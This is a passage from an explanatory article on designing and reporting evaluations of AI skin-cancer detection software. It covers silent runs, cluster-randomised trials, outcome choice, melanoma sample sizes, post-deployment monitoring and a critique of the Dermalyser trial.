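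An evaluation should compare AI-supported care with usual care. Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues point out in *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (2021) that a single dermatologist or GP, rather than a panel of experts, usually treats a patient. Usual care also includes follow-up appointments, second opinions and advice to come back if the mole changes. Comparing software with a doctor leaves these out, and few clinics are choosing between the two.

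The software version should stay the same throughout a study. DERM's version B correctly identified far more benign lesions than version A, so an average over both would not accurately reflect the performance of either. Yet the version is one of the details that trial reports most often omit, according to *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines*, a review of 65 randomised trials of medical AI.

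Researchers should also fix the threshold in advance, as the PROVE-AI team did, because a threshold chosen after the results are in will look better than it is. They should state what happens to a patient above it. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that leads to removal of a lesion if the probability of skin cancer is above 80%. The example is meant only to show clear reporting, but by the formula that links thresholds to harms, 80% would make a needless excision four times as bad as a missed cancer, which almost nobody believes. Readers can catch such a mistake only if the trial report gives the threshold.

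### The silent run

In a silent run, the software analyses every photograph while patients receive their usual care. One general practice trial, registered with the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, tests the DermEngine app this way. The trial delays the AI results by at least 24 hours so that they cannot affect care.

A silent run can show the most benefit the software could bring, as well as how accurate it is. In a hypothetical clinic, doctors see 2,000 lesions, of which 100 are cancers. They act on 92 of the cancers and miss 8. The software flags 95 of the 100, including 4 of the 8 that the doctors missed. It could therefore lead doctors to act on at most 4 more cancers, and only if they accepted every correct warning. The doctors also biopsy 400 harmless lesions, and the software could prevent only the biopsies of those it classifies as harmless. If it could catch few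 extra cancers and prevent few biopsies, there is little point in going on to a trial, however high its sensitivity.

The researchers need a plan for lesions that the software flags and the doctor dismisses. Otherwise a patient could go home with a melanoma that the software had correctly flagged. A dermatologist could later review photographs of these lesions and recall patients where necessary. This review would also find some cancers that usual care had missed.

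### Finding out which lesions were cancers

For biopsied lesions, a panel of at least three pathologists should make the diagnosis without knowing the software's result. A pathologist who knows that the software gave a high score might call a borderline lesion a melanoma, making the software appear correct. The researchers should also report how closely the panel agreed, since missing a lesion that all the pathologists call melanoma is a clearer error than missing one they disagree on.

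Lesions that nobody biopsies need follow-up, because leaving them out causes verification bias. The clinic can photograph them again after some months, and researchers can search cancer registries and pathology records for later diagnoses at the same place on the body. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, such a search could show how many of the 1,049 patients discharged by the second readers were later diagnosed with cancer.

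Follow-up can be too short or too long. A slow-growing melanoma may still be undiagnosed after six months, but by five years some of the cancers found will be new ones that were not there when the software was used. Researchers could choose two or three dates in advance and report the results at each. Some cancer registries do not record basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, so pathology records are important for finding those cases.

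### A small study of use

Next, a few clinicians see the output and can act on it. The study may need only a few hundred patients, but it should include a wide range of clinicians. Otherwise, the averages could mostly describe one doctor's patients, as they did in PROVE-AI.

The researchers would record how often clinicians use the software, how many photographs fail, how much time the software adds, and how often clinicians change a plan in each direction. They would also examine individual errors. For safety, a dermatologist should see every patient whom a clinician would have referred without the software's reassuring result.

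*Improving Skin cancer Management with ARTificial Intelligence (SMARTI)*, a protocol by Felmingham, MacNamara and colleagues, describes a plan to compare a specialist clinic before and after it introduced software. This design is cheap to run, but it cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes, such as new staff or a rush of patients after a hot summer. That matters less here because the main aim is to find problems, which developers can fix between rounds of testing as long as each round uses a single version of the software.

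### Why to randomise clinics or clinicians

A randomised comparison can detect effects that accuracy figures do not predict. *Dermoscopy use in UK primary care* describes a randomised trial in English general practice of MoleMate, an earlier imaging aid for melanoma. GPs who used it were as accurate as those giving routine care, but they referred more patients.

Assigning each lesion at random to software or usual care, the simplest design, works badly when a patient has more than one lesion. Suppose a GP examines two moles on the same woman and uses the software for only one of them. If it flags that mole, the GP will refer her, and the dermatologist will look at both. The second mole is then seen by a specialist because of the software, although the trial counts it as receiving usual care.

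Assigning patients at random solves that problem but leaves two others. Doctors may learn from the software and become better or worse at diagnosing patients assigned to usual care. If the software shortens the queue, it also does so for patients in the comparison group, so the trial would underestimate the effect on waiting times. Randomising clinics, or at least clinicians, is therefore better. A Swiss trial in the ISRCTN registry compared two groups of GPs for a similar reason. Both groups had a day of dermatology training, but one also sent photographs to a dermatologist for continuing feedback. If individual patients had been randomised instead, GPs could not have set aside what they learned from that feedback when seeing patients in the comparison group.

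Randomising clinics has a statistical cost. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, partly because they see the same doctors, so each additional patient there provides less new information. The number of patients needed rises by this factor:

1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinics. If it is 0.02 and each clinic enrols 100 patients, a trial that randomises clinics needs 2.98 times as many patients as one that randomises patients individually, or about 3,000 instead of 1,000. A crossover design, in which each clinic spends one period with the software and one without, avoids much of this increase because it compares each clinic with itself. It would avoid nearly all of the increase if the differences between clinics stayed constant.

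Doctors in such a trial also know their group before they enrol anyone, so those with the software might enrol patients with trivial lesions whom they would otherwise have sent home. Using appointment records to enrol every eligible patient would prevent this.

### Choosing outcomes

| Outcome | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Needless biopsies | Harmless lesions removed per 1,000 patients | Fewer biopsies may also mean more missed cancers |
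| Missed and delayed cancers | Cancers found later at the site of a cleared lesion, and days from first visit to treatment | A clinic that follows patients less closely will find fewer |
| Tumour thickness | Melanomas thicker than 1 mm per 1,000 patients | The average falls if doctors merely find more thin melanomas |
| Referrals | Urgent and non-urgent referrals per 1,000 patients | Patients may only have changed queues |
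| Waiting time | Days until each patient has a diagnosis or an all-clear | Leaving the urgent pathway is not the same as getting an answer |
| Results by skin tone | Each of the outcomes above, by skin tone | There may be very few cancers in patients with dark skin |

Tumour thickness is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose clinics without the software find 10 thick melanomas and 20 thin ones, while the same number of clinics with it find 10 thick and 50 thin. The share of thick melanomas falls from 33% to 17%, which could be mistaken for earlier diagnosis. It falls only because the clinics with software found 30 more thin melanomas, some of which may be overdiagnosed.

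Researchers need to plan for results by skin tone before the trial starts, because ordinary recruitment can produce almost no patients with dark skin. They could recruit clinics that serve many patients with dark skin and compare failed photographs, false alarms and waiting times across skin tones, all of which can be measured without many cancer cases. To measure missed melanomas on dark skin, they would probably have to combine data from several countries.

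Deaths matter most, but trials can rarely use them as an outcome. If 0.5% of patients have a melanoma and one in ten of those melanomas is fatal, there will be 5 deaths per 10,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4 per 10,000, a trial would need about 1.4 million patients and years of follow-up. It would also have to count deaths among all patients, not just those with melanoma, because if software finds more harmless melanomas, the death rate among people with melanoma will fall even if nobody lives longer.

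### How many melanomas are enough

If software misses none of the melanomas in a study, its true miss rate may still be above zero. The usual limit is the miss rate at which a perfect result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − miss rate)^(number of melanomas) = 0.05

If a tool misses none of the 60 melanomas in a study, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of melanomas gives nearly the same answer. The upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval would be 6%. If only 0.5% of lesions are melanomas, a study needs about 12,000 lesions to find 60.

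| Melanomas | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Lesions needed if 0.5% are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 13% | 4,200 |
| 21 | 1 | 21% | 4,200 |
| 60 | 0 | 5% | 12,000 |
| 60 | 1 | 8% | 12,000 |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 18,600 |
| 234 | 6 | 5% | 46,800 |

The second row shows the result from Papachristou and colleagues' study of Dermalyser in Sweden. Even if Dermalyser had detected every melanoma, the study could not have ruled out a miss rate of one in eight. Every lesion in the study had already worried a doctor, so about 8% were melanomas, and reaching 60 melanomas would have taken only about 720 such lesions.

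Planning a study on the assumption that the software will miss nothing is risky. Software with a true miss rate of 2% would detect all of 60 melanomas only 30% of the time. A study of this software would need about 234 melanomas for an 80% chance of excluding a miss rate above 5% (last row).

A randomised trial of missed melanomas would have to be larger still. To detect a fall from 5% to 2% in the share of melanomas that doctors miss, it would need nearly 600 melanomas in each group, or more than 230,000 lesions in total if 0.5% of lesions are melanomas. Needless biopsies are much easier to study. If doctors normally remove or refer 40% of harmless lesions, a trial could detect a fall to 35% with about 1,500 such lesions in each group, before allowing for the effect of randomising clinics. Most randomised trials will therefore be able to show whether software reduces needless procedures,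 but the evidence on missed melanomas will have to come from large silent runs and monitoring.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once the software is in routine use, the clinic's cameras, patients and referral habits will change, and so will the software. Monitoring therefore needs at least one measure that quickly detects these changes and one that counts actual harm.

The share of lesions flagged responds quickly to changes in the software or the patients. If a service examines 1,000 lesions a month and normally flags 35%, chance alone will rarely move the figure outside a range of about 30% to 40%. A month outside that range is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the software has become less accurate, because cancer may have become more common or GPs may be referring different patients.

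Missed cancers take much longer to count. If 0.5% of the 650 lesions cleared each month are cancers, the service misses about three a month and learns of them only when patients return. If that number doubled, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance in any one month. A dermatologist who checked a random tenth of the cleared lesions would see only about four cancers a year, so a spot check could detect a severe failure but not a modest decline. Linking every cleared patient to later cancer records would be slower but far more informative.

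All of this requires the service to keep each photograph, score and version number. A new version should go through its own silent run before anyone acts on its results.

### What the reporting standards require

Several groups have drawn up checklists for studies of medical AI, each for a different kind of study:

- **CLEAR Derm**, the 25-item checklist by Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, is for reports on new skin image software. It covers cameras and artefacts such as pen marks, skin tone and how researchers assessed it, and images of diseases missing from training. It calls for histopathology for cancers and an explanation of how other lesions got their labels.
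- **STARD-AI** is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or modified 18 items in an older guideline. The STARD-AI checklist covers whether patients were consecutive, whether the threshold was pre-specified or exploratory, how researchers chose the sample size, and whether the mix of diseases matches that of the intended patients.
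- **DECIDE-AI** is for small, early studies in which the software affects real patients. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how often users agreed with the software, any errors or harm, how easy it was to use, and any changes made to it during the study. A comparison group is optional.
- **CONSORT-AI** adds 14 items to the general guideline for randomised trials. They include the software version, the handling of poor images, the way the output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of the software's errors.
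- **QUADAS-2** is for reviewers who judge other people's accuracy studies. They rate the risk of bias in patient selection, the test itself, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of patients through the study.

The first four are standards for reporting, so a weak study can satisfy them. For example, a team that chose its threshold after seeing the results meets the relevant STARD-AI item by disclosing that. Reports of randomised trials are already fairly complete. The 65 trials in the *Concordance* review reported a median of 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, although only 10 mentioned using the guideline. Only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it.

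QUADAS-2 assesses study quality more directly, and dermatology studies do poorly on it. *Deep learning models across the range of skin disease* (Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of 64 models for skin diseases other than cancer, in which 92% of the studies had a high risk of bias as judged by QUADAS-2 and CLEAR Derm. Diao and colleagues applied QUADAS-2 to studies of pigmented lesions and found that the main problem was patient selection, because most studies included only lesions that were already suspicious or due for biopsy. They considered the reference standard generally acceptable because most studies used histopathology, so readers can learn little from their ratings about disagreement between pathologists.

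*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), the successor to QUADAS-2, appeared in February 2026. Reviewers using it first describe the ideal trial for their question, then judge each estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. This suits skin cancer software because the same study can measure specificity fairly accurately and sensitivity badly.

### The Dermalyser trial

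The randomised trial of Dermalyser, which began in November 2025, meets many of these requirements. According to the registration that Syfrah reproduces, it is open to adults who ask a primary care doctor to check a lesion, or whose doctor notices a suspicious one. It compares the app with usual care. The plan is for about 30 centres in Sweden, Germany, Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia, although the eight listed in January 2026 were all Swedish. Half the centres start with the app and half without, and they swap when 1,500 of the 3,000 patients have joined.

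Doctors in the app phase of the trial can use the app when they see a reason to. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to the app, which is what a health service would be paying for. If doctors use it for only a third of lesions, any effect will be much smaller than if they used it for all of them, so the results will be hard to interpret without a record of how often they used it.

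The main weakness is the primary outcome, which is the number of skin cancers that doctors remove or refer, as a percentage of all lesions included. No other outcome is registered. Suppose 10% of the lesions are cancers and doctors without the app act on 90% of them. The outcome is then 9%, and even a perfect app could raise it only to 10%. With 1,500 lesions in each group, the trial would have about a 15% chance of detecting that difference, before allowing for the effect of randomising centres. If doctors acted on only 70% of cancers without the app and 95% with it, the chance would be about 70%.

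The outcome also depends on which lesions doctors include. If doctors with the app checked 1,800 lesions instead of 1,500 and found the same 150 cancers, the figure would fall from 10% to 8.3%, although no patient would be worse off. The outcome does not count harmless lesions that doctors remove or refer, even though reducing these is one of the trial's stated aims. The researchers will have the diagnoses needed to count them, and comparing those counts may be more informative.

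Some other features limit what the trial can show:

- It excludes people with type V or VI skin, so it will provide no evidence for them.
- It has no blinding, so pathologists may learn of the app's warning from a referral letter.
- Doctors who start with the app may learn from it and perform better after the swap, which would make the two groups more alike.
- The registration does not give a software version or threshold, though the researchers plan to share the full protocol.
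- It will probably include few melanomas. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 3,000 lesions would contain 15, and at 3% they would contain 90.

The researchers will follow patients for up to five years, which should reveal many of the cancers that doctors left in place, a clear advantage over most earlier studies. Recruitment may be difficult because the study needs about 100 patients per centre, and the earlier Swedish study enrolled only about six per centre (228 patients at 36 centres). The start has already slipped by two months from September 2025, the date given in an earlier version of the registration, which BiotechHunter reproduces.

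### The objection that trials are too slow

Many developers would say that software changes too fast for this sequence. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, for example, describes tests of Dermalyser version 0.1 in spring 2021, when the network had trained on 6,714 images. The randomised trial should have the data for its main result in May 2027, six years later, and is due to end in December 2031. Since those first tests, foundation models have overtaken networks of that kind. By the time a trial has results, doctors may no longer be able to get the version it tested.

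Trial results may remain partly useful after the software is updated, because a trial also measures things that change more slowly, such as whether GPs act on a reassuring result or whether patients discharged from one queue join another. Some of this behaviour could still change with an update, because doctors may rely more on a version they know to be better.

Most updates arguably do not need a new randomised trial. The old and new versions can be tested on the same photographs from patients with known outcomes. If their results differ for only a few lesions, experts can examine each difference, and the original trial's result probably still applies. If they differ for many, the new version is in effect a different product and needs its own trial. The developer must not have access to the photographs, or repeated testing will make them as unreliable as the older public test sets.

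Silent runs can also be quick in a large health service. About 2.5% of the lesions in DERM's NHS data were melanomas, so finding 234 melanomas would require about 9,400 lesions. England's urgent pathway receives roughly that many eligible patients in a week. Pathology results would take some weeks more, and follow-up of cleared lesions much longer, but a serious loss of sensitivity would show up early.

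The objection is therefore strong against a full trial of every version, or any trial that waits to count deaths, but much weaker against a single randomised comparison for each use of the software, especially when a health service is introducing it anyway. If the 18 trusts in South East England started using DERM in random order over several months, the trusts still waiting would be the comparison group, though some would face a short delay.
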